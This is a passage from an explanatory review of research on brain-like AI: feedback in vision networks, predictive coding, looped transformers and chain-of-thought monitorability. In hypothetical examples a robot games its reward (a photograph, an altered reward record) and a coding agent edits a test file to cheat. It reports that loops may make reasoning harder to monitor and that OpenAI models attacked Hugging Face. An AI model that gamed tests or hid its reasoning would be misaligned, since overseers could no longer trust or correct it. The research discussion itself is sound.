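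| Corruption | Standard network | Repeated passes, no feedback | Repeated passes with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Lower contrast | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| Pixelation | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| Random noise | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

Feedback probably gave a real but small benefit. The network with feedback beat the matched control on seven of the eight corruptions, but by no more than 0.022, and the standard network did better than both on random noise. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs of the same network on clean retina images, which was a little over 0.01.

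Feedback had a larger effect on learning from few examples. With eight training photographs per category, the feedback network named 1.6% of new ImageNet pictures correctly, while the feedforward network named 0.12%, barely above chance. With 512 per category, the scores were 64% and 59%. On the full dataset, with about 1,280 per category, both passed 72%. These runs didn't equalize computation either, but we would expect this pattern from an inductive bias.

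### Adversarial attacks and the wiring of a fly

Random noise is an easier test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. Calhas and Oliveira ran no such attacks, but Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues did in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026). Their networks had to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The attacker could repaint the object's surface to make a collision look like a miss.

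One of the networks, RAFT, estimates motion and then refines its estimate by applying the same weights repeatedly, so more rounds add computation but no parameters. RAFT resisted attackers who could use its internal workings to design the surface considerably better with 12 rounds than with 6, though going from 1 round to 6 made little difference. More rounds didn't help against attackers without that access, and in fog or with a shaking camera, 12 rounds did worse than fewer. Because the gain appeared only when attackers used the network's internals, the extra rounds may make weaknesses harder to find without removing them. When the team retrained RAFT on the low-resolution input that the fly model gets, the benefit of extra rounds mostly disappeared.

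The fly model, FlyNet, imitates the brain more literally. It has 45,669 model neurons, and its 1.51 million connections follow a map of the connections in a fruit fly's visual system. It has only 734 trainable parameters. The researchers compared it with a network that had the same types of neuron but no detailed wiring map, and with a pruned version of that network with the same number of connections as FlyNet.

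FlyNet performed well under flicker, noise and other ordinary corruptions, and it used only 0.186 billion operations per decision, compared with 27,402 billion for RAFT with 12 rounds. But the pruned network was about as efficient without the fly's wiring, and FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every type of adversarial attack. The comparison puts FlyNet at somewhat of a disadvantage, since training could adjust 1.5 million numbers in the pruned network. The team also trained only one network of each design. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that copying a brain's wiring protects against attack.

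Some of the protection against ordinary corruptions doesn't seem to need recurrence either. A feedforward network given 5 or 10 video frames instead of 2 became more robust to every ordinary corruption tested. The improvement apparently comes from averaging over time, and recurrence is only one way to do that.

FlyNet inherited one of the fly's weaknesses. If a moving pattern swaps its light and dark areas from frame to frame, flies and people see it moving backward. FlyNet made the same error, and the adversarial surfaces disrupted the same motion signal. The researchers could fool the network without access to it by designing a surface that reversed this signal. Here, at least, likeness to an animal made a failure predictable, as supporters of brain-like AI would hope, because the network had copied the animal's flaw.

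### Better eyes and the choice of goal

In all of these experiments the researchers chose the task, such as naming the object or predicting a collision, so the results are not direct evidence of which goal an agent would learn from ambiguous training.

Better vision could still help during training. If the camera could tell a cup from a photograph of one, the kitchen robot would no longer earn reward by holding up the photograph. But better vision wouldn't stop a robot that had learned to alter the recorded reward, because that doesn't depend on fooling the camera.

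Recurrence in vision could affect the goal itself. If feedback makes a cup's shape easy to recognize even when a book hides the handle, "fetch the cup" becomes easier to learn in the red-cup kitchen, and the robot might be less likely to learn "fetch the red thing". The shift toward abstract features that Xie and colleagues found makes this conceivable. But color would still be available from the first sweep, and the robot might rely on that instead. To find out, researchers would need robots whose visual systems differ in feedback but recognize blue cups equally well. Otherwise, they could mistake a robot that brings the ball because it can't make out the cup for one that wants the ball.

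## Predictive coding and whether it leads to different learning

The vision experiments mostly treat feedback as an aid to seeing. Predictive coding, an influential theory of the cortex, gives feedback a role in learning as well. If the cortex changes its connections by a different rule from the one that trains language models, an AI system that used the cortex's rule might learn something different from the same data.

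In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and lower areas send up only what the predictions missed. The model explained why some neurons in V1 respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so higher areas predict them better than lines that stop abruptly, leaving less error for these neurons to signal.

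People now use the name "predictive coding" for three different claims:

- The cortex *represents* prediction errors. Some neurons respond to the gap between what higher areas predict and what arrives from below.
- The cortex *perceives* by reducing these errors. After an image arrives, activity shifts until the predictions fit it as well as possible.
- The cortex *learns* by reducing these errors. Connections change so that the errors will be smaller next time.

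Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a brain could recognize objects in a single forward sweep and use errors only to adjust its connections. Some definitions of predictive coding are stricter. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) lists six requirements, including separate groups of neurons for predictions and errors, and predictions that express uncertainty.

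### One unit, worked through

Suppose an image sets the activity of a lower unit to $y$. A higher unit with activity $x$ predicts that the lower unit's activity will be $wx$, where $w$ is the strength of the connection between them. The network's "energy" adds up the squared errors:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - wx)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2.$$

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the lower unit's activity. The second measures how far $x$ is from zero, its expected value before any image arrives.

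Let $y = 2$ and $w = 1$, and let $x$ start at 0. The activity $x$ then moves in whatever direction lowers the energy, at a rate of

$$-\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = w(y - wx) - x.$$

If each step moves $x$ by a quarter of this amount, the network settles as follows:

| Step | Activity $x$ | Prediction error $y - wx$ | Energy $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
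| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Settled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $x = 1$ both errors equal 1, so the pull from the image balances the pull toward zero and $x$ settles there. According to the theory, perception is this process of settling.

The connection weight $w$ then changes in proportion to $(y - wx)x = 1 \times 1 = 1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 1.1, and the next time the same image appears, the prediction error settles at about 0.9 instead of 1. This learning rule uses only the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Neuroscientists find this appealing because a real synapse has access to little else.

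### Which changes first, activity or connections?

Standard AI training uses an algorithm called backpropagation to compute weight changes. It runs the network forward, holds every unit's activity at the resulting value, and works backward from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. The weights change first, and this changes the units' activity when the network next runs.

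A predictive coding network does this in the opposite order. Its activity settles toward a pattern that fits the correct answer, and then its weights change to make that pattern more likely. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this "prospective configuration", because the network first finds the activity it should have after learning.

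In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell.

The smallest network for this has one unit for the sight of the river, one hidden unit, and one output unit each for the sound and the smell. If every connection has strength 1 and every unit just adds up its inputs, the sight of the river produces a prediction of 1 for both outputs. The correct outputs are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

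Backpropagation weakens the connection from the hidden unit to the sound. It also weakens the connection from the river to the hidden unit, which the smell depends on too. In predictive coding, the hidden unit's activity first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the river's input and the two correct outputs. At that level the network predicts too little smell, so the learning rule *strengthens* the connection to the smell, which makes up for most of the damage. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update gives:

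| | Before | After backpropagation | After predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sound | 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation corrects more of the error in one update, but it has a larger side effect. The prediction of the smell falls 56% as much as the prediction of the sound, compared with 17% under predictive coding.

### Error signals in monkeys' face areas

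Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, looked for prediction errors in three successive face-processing regions of the inferotemporal cortex (IT). They moved the eyes, nose and mouth around inside the outline of a monkey's face and showed the pictures to two macaques. Of the 21 pictures they analyzed, eight had the parts where a face could have them, and 13 had impossible arrangements, such as a single eye in the middle. All 21 initially drove the first region almost as strongly as a complete face did.

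If higher regions recognize a face and predict where its parts should be, their predictions should cancel some of the first region's response to normal faces. That region's response to the normal arrangements did fall by 18% between an early window (60 to 90 milliseconds after the picture appeared) and a later one (100 to 130 milliseconds), while its response to the odd arrangements barely changed. By the later window, about two thirds of the recording sites in the first region responded more to the odd arrangements, while most sites in the highest region still responded more to the normal ones. Pictures that produced strong early responses in the higher regions also tended to produce weak later responses in the first region.

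Issa and colleagues then tried to reproduce this pattern with simple circuit models. Models in which some units carry errors succeeded. Models with only forward connections failed, as did models in which neighboring units inhibit each other or in which feedback reinforces expected features.

This is good evidence that some neurons in IT represent something like prediction errors, though the effect made up only about 15% of the spiking. It is much weaker evidence that the brain perceives by reducing those errors. In the best-fitting model, feedback had no influence on what the network perceived, although models with such an influence also fit well. The experiment did not measure learning.

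### Looking for backpropagation in the brain

If the brain learns by something like backpropagation, learning signals should begin at the top of the visual hierarchy and travel down. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for these signals in brain recordings of people viewing photographs. They ran the same photographs through eight vision models and computed the gradients, the signals that backpropagation uses to change a model's weights. They tested how well these gradients predicted brain activity, using fMRI scans of eight people for location and magnetic recordings of four others for timing.

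The gradients did predict some brain activity that the models' forward activity could not, mostly in higher visual areas and more than half a second after the image appeared. But the order was wrong in both space and time. In DINOv3, the model studied most closely, the forward activity of deeper layers tended to match areas further from V1, while the gradients of deeper layers tended to match areas closer to it. Gradients from all layers also matched the brain best at the same moment, instead of one after another from the deepest layer to the shallowest.

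The result counts against the idea that the brain runs a close copy of backpropagation, but not decisively. The spatial trends were weak, with correlations of 0.35 for forward activity and −0.27 for gradients. The magnetic recordings were analyzed at one sample every 33 milliseconds, which could hide a fast downward wave. The brain may also learn from a different training signal than DINOv3 does, in which case its learning signals would look different even if it used backpropagation.

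The result isn't evidence for predictive coding either. When a predictive coding network learns to classify images, the error also starts at the output and spreads down layer by layer, so the missing downward wave is a problem for that version of the theory too. In Rao and Ballard's version, errors start with the image instead, and Raugel and colleagues didn't test such a network.

Some of these theories may be hard to distinguish using recordings, even in principle. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) compares predictive coding with a network in which a central controller sends the output's error directly to every layer. In linear networks with two hidden layers, both settle to the same activity and differ only before they settle. In much deeper networks, their final activity differs too.

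Some behavioral evidence fits the idea that activity settles before connections change. Song and colleagues modeled an earlier experiment in which people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, on some trials, people saw a red background but felt the push that had gone with blue. These trials changed how people moved the next time the background was blue, even though the trials hadn't shown blue.

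A small predictive coding network reproduced the effect. The familiar push reactivated the hidden unit for the "blue" context, so the connections from that unit changed. When the same network was trained with backpropagation, the unit stayed inactive and its connections did not change. This suggests that people work out which context they are in before they learn from an error. Predictive coding could do this, but it is probably not the only mechanism that could.

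### Do language models match the brain because both predict words?

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and their internal activity is a good predictor of brain activity in people listening to speech. Some researchers have taken this as evidence for predictive coding. Their argument is about a shared training signal rather than a shared learning rule, since a transformer that predicts words still learns by backpropagation.

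Two findings made the argument popular. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in people's brains as they listened to a story, and found activity related to a word up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analyzed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories, and found that language models matched brain activity better with added information about words further ahead.

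Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a simpler explanation. They argue that next-word prediction is one of many tasks that lead a network to discover useful features of language, such as topics and parts of speech. On their account, any system with such features will match the brain fairly well, whatever its objective.

One study compared 97 representations, taken from language models, translation systems and other language software, with brain scans of five people who had each heard about five hours of podcasts. Representations that were better for predicting the next word matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.847. But the match was also strongly correlated with how well a representation transferred to other language tasks in general, and even to translating English into German. The correlation with next-word prediction therefore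 doesn't show that prediction is the brain's objective, since the same reasoning would imply that translating into German is too.

Their other argument comes from comparing the layers of a single language model. If shared prediction explained the match, the late layers should resemble the brain most, because they are the best at predicting the next word. But the middle layers matched better in nearly every part of the cortex the researchers analyzed. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) found that the match depends on a model's main, general features and not on its idiosyncratic ones, which also fits the feature explanation.

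Brain activity before a word begins is weaker evidence of prediction than it seemed. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, point out that neighboring words carry information about each other. As Antonello (2026) explains in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a brain that responded only to "Statue of" would already show activity related to "Liberty". Schönmann's team found the same apparent signs of prediction in a fixed code for the current word and in the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. The usual statistical corrections did not remove the problem.

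People seem to predict language to some extent. The less likely a word is in its context, the more it tends to affect the N400, an electrical brain response, and the review *Linguistics and human brain* describes this kind of relationship as reliable. But a response to surprising words doesn't show that the surprise changes the brain's connections, or that the brain learns language mainly by predicting it. This similarity between language models and brains is therefore weak evidence that they learn in the same way, and no evidence that they acquire similar goals.

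### Less interference in small networks

Whether or not the brain uses predictive coding, engineers can train artificial networks with it and see whether they learn differently. Song and colleagues trained one network by predictive coding and another by backpropagation, switching between two tasks after every four weight updates. Each task was to sort pictures of clothing into five categories, and both used the same five output units. The predictive coding network forgot less of the task it wasn't practicing and relearned it better.

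Predictive coding also did better when the network had few examples, when it had to update after every example, and when the researchers kept changing what some of the outputs meant. Its advantage was especially large in the last case, which resembles the bear's problem because the network has to change some associations without disturbing the rest.

These networks were tiny by current standards. The network that learned the two clothing tasks had four layers, with 32 units in each hidden layer. The largest test used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Backpropagation also did relatively badly when it updated the weights after every example, because it relies on averaging over many examples to smooth out erratic changes. Developers of large models average this way, so they would probably gain less from switching to predictive coding.

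Song and colleagues suggest that the brain needs other mechanisms to protect old memories from new ones. One candidate is replay, in which a network revisits earlier experiences while it learns. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) reports that networks using predictive coding replay retained earlier tasks 15.3% better on average than networks using backpropagation-based replay.

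### The difference may disappear in large networks

Predictive coding networks have since grown. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. But a later analysis gives reason to doubt that large networks would keep the advantages of small ones.

In the one-unit example, settling halved the energy from 2 to 1, because the higher unit's activity moved far enough to absorb much of the error. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, show what happens with many units. For a linear network, the energy after settling is

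$$F^* = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{s},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary squared error that backpropagation reduces. The one-unit example has the same form, with $\mathcal{L} = 2$ and $s = 1 + w^2 = 2$.

Wide networks need their connections scaled down, or their outputs explode during training. With this scaling and $N$ hidden units in one layer, $s$ is roughly $1 + 1/N$, so it falls from 2 with one unit to about 1.001 with 1,000. When $s$ is this close to 1, the hidden activity hardly moves before the weights change, and the two learning rules make almost the same changes.

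In deeper networks, the relative difference between the two rules is proportional to depth divided by width. Large language models are much wider than they are deep. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and uses 2,880 numbers per token, so its width is 80 times its depth. The proof covers only linear networks whose activity has fully settled, but Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in small transformers and other nonlinear networks. They trained these for only 100 steps, partly because the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 rounds of settling.

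Rafal Bogacz co-wrote both this analysis and the prospective configuration paper, and the two can be reconciled. Predictive coding differs from backpropagation when the correct answer shifts a network's activity substantially before the weights change. The difference mostly disappears if the network is very wide, gets only a slight push toward the correct answer, or has too little time to settle. The later paper suggests that the brain may be wide enough for predictive coding to implement backpropagation there. In that case, giving an AI system a brain-like learning rule would be no reason to expect it to generalize as the brain does.

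The largest practical success also came from staying close to backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection. Its top five guesses missed the correct category for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. They got this result by nudging the outputs very slightly toward or away from the correct answer, which makes the weight changes approximate backpropagation's. The more common method, clamping, holds the outputs at fixed values, which in these tests were shifted from the network's own answer toward or away from the correct one. Clamping did about as well as nudging on an easier set of photographs but clearly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

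In smaller tests, Kerjan and colleagues found that performance depended a good deal on how they measured error and how many examples they averaged over, but little on which learning rule they used. This favors the view that training matters more than brain-like design, although they compared the networks' accuracy, not their out-of-distribution behavior.

Gütlin and colleagues trained a single recurrent architecture on videos with different learning rules. One version kept its learning signals within each level of the hierarchy, as predictive coding requires, and another used ordinary backpropagation throughout. Activity in both versions matched activity in human visual cortex about as well as standard vision models do, or better. Versions that also subtracted predictions from the incoming signal, as in Rao and Ballard's original predictive coding model of the cortex, matched it less well,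 especially in higher areas.

### Would it change a system's goals?

None of these experiments tested whether predictive coding gives a system different goals or makes it behave more safely. The closest tests used three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, on which Song and colleagues found that predictive coding earned more reward than backpropagation. But both networks learned from the same reward, so a better learning rule might only help the kitchen robot discover the photograph trick sooner.

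The learning rule could still affect which goal a robot learns when the training data fits more than one, as in the red-cup kitchen, because training might follow a different path under each rule. Researchers could test this by comparing robots with the same architecture but different learning rules. They would have to use a network small enough for the rules to differ, so the result might not carry over to large models.

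If later training interfered less with earlier learning, a model might keep its safety training for longer, but it might equally keep an unwanted goal it had picked up early on.

Predictive coding could improve safety by making it easier to tell when a network might be wrong. A user could fix the output to each possible answer and measure the remaining energy, which should be higher for poor answers because they leave more error throughout the network. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) examined this idea in predictive coding classifiers. The networks' activity barely changed after the first forward pass, so the energies gave essentially the same information as an ordinary classifier's probabilities.

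## What recurrence changes in language and reasoning models

Experiments on vision and predictive coding rarely isolate the effect of architecture, because adding feedback or a new learning rule usually also changes a network's size, computing time or training. Small language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can invent the facts a model learns, train standard and recurrent versions on the same data, and see which versions can use those facts in ways that did not appear in training.

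### Running the same layers again

A standard transformer with eight layers has eight different sets of weights. A looped transformer might have four sets and use each of them twice. If $h^{(r)}$ is the model's activity after $r$ loops and $f$ is the whole stack of layers, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)}).$$

After the last loop, the model converts its activity into a prediction in the usual way. Because every loop applies the same $f$, extra loops add computation but no weights, and developers can change the number of loops after training.

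Raschka describes two open models of this kind. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, and the larger version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Running layers again takes about as much computation as adding the same number of new layers, so looping mainly saves memory. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because more loops improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

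Looping lets the first layer use what the last layer computed about the same token, without passing it through written text. Looping therefore resembles cortical feedback more closely than Mamba's recurrence does. The resemblance is still loose, because higher and lower areas of the cortex exchange signals while both are active, whereas a looped transformer finishes each pass before it starts the next.

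### Facts that never appeared in combination

Kohli and colleagues built an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, with 40,000 facts that each link one entity to another. They trained every model on all the individual facts and on 273,600 two-step combinations, similar in form to "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono".

The researchers randomly chose 5% of the facts, about 2,000, and left them out of all the training combinations. They then tested the models on nearly 2,000 combinations made entirely of these facts. A model had to combine two facts it had learned only separately, and answer without writing any steps.

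A standard transformer with four layers failed completely. The same four layers used twice learned the task after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and used four times they needed about 2,000. A standard transformer with eight layers scored zero on the set-aside facts however long it trained, even though it does as much computation per answer as four layers used twice and has twice as many layer weights.

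Size and computing power therefore can't explain the difference. When unrolled, the looped model is an eight-layer transformer whose last four layers must have the same weights as its first four. This restriction seems to rule out solutions that fit the training data but fail on the set-aside facts.

In the *Imagine* example, a standard transformer's early layers look up the performer, John Lennon, and its later layers look up his spouse, so the later layers need their own copy of the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Training pushes the model to store that copy only if the fact has served as the second step in some training example. A set-aside fact has never been used that way, so the model may store it only in its early layers. By the time the model has worked out "John Lennon", the signal has left those layers and can't return. In a looped model, the signal goes back to the first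 layer and passes through the early layers again, so the model can look up the fact there.

Kohli and colleagues checked this explanation by translating the activity after each layer into the model's top prediction at that point. On set-aside facts, the eight-layer model did not reach the equivalent of "John Lennon" until about the seventh layer and never reached the equivalent of "Yoko Ono", while the looped model reached both.

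The looped models learned in three stages: they first memorized the training examples, then learned to answer new combinations of familiar facts, and only much later learned to combine the set-aside facts. Anyone who stopped training after the second stage would have concluded that looping made no difference.

This is strong evidence that architecture can change generalization, since the models had the same data, learning rule and training signal. But it comes from one kind of puzzle and from small models with a separate token for every entity and relation. A large language model's training text combines well-known facts in many different ways, so training favors storing them in the later layers too. The gap would probably be widest for obscure facts that the training text mentions only in isolation.

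### Longer chains

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of two facts and added longer chains whenever accuracy passed 95%. One looped model needed more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four facts, but fewer than about 8,000 for each additional fact after that, apparently because it had found a general rule for following a chain.

The researchers then gave the trained models extra loops and tested them on chains longer than any they had trained on. They repeated the test with models all trained on chains of up to 12 facts, because models with more loops had also learned longer chains.

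| Loops in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain solved with extra loops | Same, after training on chains of up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |

Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not extend to longer chains at all, but looping did not guarantee success either. Models trained with four or fewer loops gained nothing from extra loops later. The starting weights also mattered a good deal. In the main experiments, the researchers set them so that each layer at first passed its input on unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of the same five-loop model, differing only in the random numbers they started from, ranged from no improvement with extra loops to a clear one. Knowing that a model is looped is therefore not enough to predict how far it will generalize.

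Too many loops also make a model's answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The gap grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower on long chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make the model answer wrongly. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

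*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) looks inside two kinds of looped transformer to find out why long chains fail. One kind, used by Kohli and colleagues, passes each intermediate result along the text from one relation to the next. The other keeps its running result in one place and marks which relation comes next. Accuracy fell to 9.4% when the researchers erased that mark at the fourteenth step, beyond the longest chain in training, and returned to 93.8% when they restored it using a pattern taken from earlier steps.

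Both kinds deteriorate on very long chains because these internal signals become unreliable and the models rarely correct their mistakes. Even a small error rate therefore adds up over many steps. If each step were right 99% of the time, a chain of 20 steps would come out right 82% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37%.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Suppose someone either flips a light switch or leaves it alone at each of 20 moments, and a robot has to say whether the light is now on. The robot could update its answer after each moment, or it could wait until the end and count all the flips at once. A recurrent network that keeps only a running summary has to do something like updating after each moment. A transformer can look back at the whole record, so it doesn't have to learn the step-by-step rule.

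In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using more than 200,000 training runs to find the smallest training set from which each architecture could learn such a task. When trained on only the final answer to the light-switch problem, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples for sequences of up to 10 steps and failed on sequences of up to 20 steps even with the largest training set. A single-layer LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, needed 21 examples for sequences of up to 10 steps and 64 for sequences of up to 20.

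This recurrence runs from token to token, not from the last layer back to the first, so the result doesn't show that looped transformers would have the same advantage. The result also doesn't extend to every network called recurrent. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks to count up to 50 objects and tested them on up to 100. Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, passed every version of the test. Newer ones such as RWKV did considerably worse, which Chang and Bisk attribute to the design choices that allow training on many tokens in parallel.

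Transformers' success depended on how they represented a token's position in the text. One of the easier tests was like checking whether a model trained to count bananas up to 100, but apples only up to 50, could count 100 apples. Two-layer transformers scored between 76% and 100%, depending on the method. The choice of method had a large effect on generalization, though few people would think of it as brain-like or unbrain-like.

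### From puzzles to ordinary language

The effects of an architectural change on puzzles may be a poor guide to its effects on ordinary text. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by changing a different part of the transformer, the fixed curves that every layer applies to its numbers. One such curve reduces most negative values almost to zero. The researchers replaced these with adjustable curves, tuned them for one task, then froze them and trained new models from scratch using them.

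On toy problems such as adding four-digit numbers, the tuned transformers learned two to three times as fast, and on some tasks they generalized better. But the curves worked well only on the task they were tuned on or close relatives, and on other toy problems many did worse than the standard curves. On children's stories, tuning usually improved next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point. These small gains carried over well between English and computer code.

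Teney and colleagues didn't vary recurrence, and their models were tiny. Still, their results are a reason for caution about Kohli and colleagues' experiment, which used artificial facts, because an architecture can greatly change performance on a narrow puzzle but hardly matter for language. Kohli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with looped models trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Compared with standard models of the same effective depth, the looped models were better at reasoning but worse at memorizing facts and predicting text.

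*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) comes closer to the work of AI agents because it tests models that must combine calls to software tools. In some experiments, researchers added loops to existing models and compared them with the originals. The looped versions do more computation per token, so the researchers also tested larger models that need roughly as much computation to run, or more. None of the tests required a model to recover from a failed call, where an agent's persistence or willingness to cheat would be more likely to show.

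### Does writing the steps down close the gap?

A standard transformer can also solve the *Imagine* problem by writing "The performer is John Lennon" before it answers. Like a loop, this sends the name back to the early layers, which can then look up his spouse.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' results show how much written steps can help, and that the best way to teach them depends on the architecture. In one task, the models had to add up to 20 numbers and give the remainder after division by 5. Some learned only from final answers. Others learned to write out the running totals, either after reading all the numbers or immediately after each one. The smallest sufficient training sets were:

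| | Final answer only | Totals after all the numbers | Total after each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not learned | 1,700 | 2 million |
| LSTM | Not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

The transformer does best when it writes its totals at the end, because it then has direct access to both the numbers and the totals it has already written. The LSTM can easily update a total as each number arrives, but to write the totals at the end, it has to hold the whole list in its summary first.

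These figures make it hard to argue that either architecture or training matters more overall. Changing when the totals appear alters the amount of data an LSTM needs by a factor of about 850. Changing the architecture alters the amount needed by a factor of 40 in one format and, in the opposite direction, by a factor of 25,000 in the other. A developer would need to know both the architecture and the training format to predict which model would learn more easily.

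Even with written totals, the transformer did not seem to learn a single rule for sequences of every length. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a "sharing factor":

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{examples needed by separate models, one for each length}}{\text{examples needed by one model for all lengths}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is well above 1, what a model learns from short sequences helps it with long ones. For transformers that wrote their totals at the end, $\kappa$ was 0.28. Training a separate model for each length would take only 280 examples altogether for every 1,000 that a single model for all lengths would need, so the different lengths interfered with each other. The LSTM's $\kappa$ was well above 1 when it learned from final answers or wrote a total after each number, and those were also the cases in which it could handle sequences longer than any it had trained on.

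Written reasoning therefore lets a transformer do much of what it couldn't otherwise do without recurrence, but some differences remain between how transformers and recurrent networks generalize. Large reasoning models train on far more varied problems than these, which may lead them to learn more general rules.

### What people can still read

When a model writes out its intermediate steps, people and other programs can check them for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this a promising but imperfect method of oversight that may be fragile.

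Loops could reduce how much reasoning a model needs to write down, so reports that OpenAI had used them in GPT-6 Astra caused alarm. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies following its example and going further, which they thought might happen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. He expected written reasoning to become harder to monitor anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

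*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found that more looping made reasoning less readable on some tasks, but that looped models' reasoning was no less readable overall than that of comparable models without loops. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), partly supports Pachocki's reply. It reports that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. But some architectural changes had the same effect, so architecture also matters. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

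Repeated layers add to a model's opaque serial depth just as new ones do, so a standard transformer with 192 different layers could carry out as long a chain of hidden reasoning as Ouro's 48 layers run four times. Raschka quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, loops in Astra have not yet greatly increased opaque serial depth. Loops could still make a later increase easier, because a developer can add more of them without storing more weights or even retraining the model. For example, a company might test how readable a model's reasoning is at four loops and then run the model at eight.

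Researchers can sometimes read and change a model's hidden steps. Kohli and colleagues read the intermediate entities in their models' activity, and Liang and colleagues swapped one for another and saw the final answer change. But both groups knew in advance what the intermediate results should be, and each result had its own token. Nobody has a list of expected results for an agent that is deciding whether to delete a file. Liang and colleagues also found that looped models sometimes reached the right answer by a shortcut, without representing every intermediate result, so a tool that looks for the expected steps may find nothing even when the answer is correct.

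### Better reasoning and different goals

These experiments all measure whether a model gets the right answer or how readable its reasoning is, and none gives a model a choice between goals. But a gain in competence can look like a change in goals. Suppose a household robot has learned that it must not vacuum where someone is asleep and, separately, that the baby sleeps in the back room. If it can't combine these facts, it will wake the baby without meaning to. A looped robot might combine them and behave better. With the same ability, a coding agent could combine "my score depends on the test file" with "I can edit the test file" and discover a way to cheat.

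The closest thing to evidence about goals comes from a mistake Kohli and colleagues found in an early version of their data. Looped models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle chains of 80, but the models' activity showed that they made little use of the start of the chain and mostly inferred the answer from the last few relations. "Follow the whole chain" and "look at the end" gave the same answers often enough that training didn't distinguish between them, much as "fetch the cup" and "fetch the red thing" earn the same reward in the red-cup kitchen.

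The looped models learned the intended rule only after the researchers rebuilt the artificial world so that they could no longer infer the answer from the last few relations alone. In this case the architecture made the intended solution possible, but the data determined whether the models learned it. The shortcut was a way of computing an answer, not a goal, so the parallel with an agent's aims is only suggestive.

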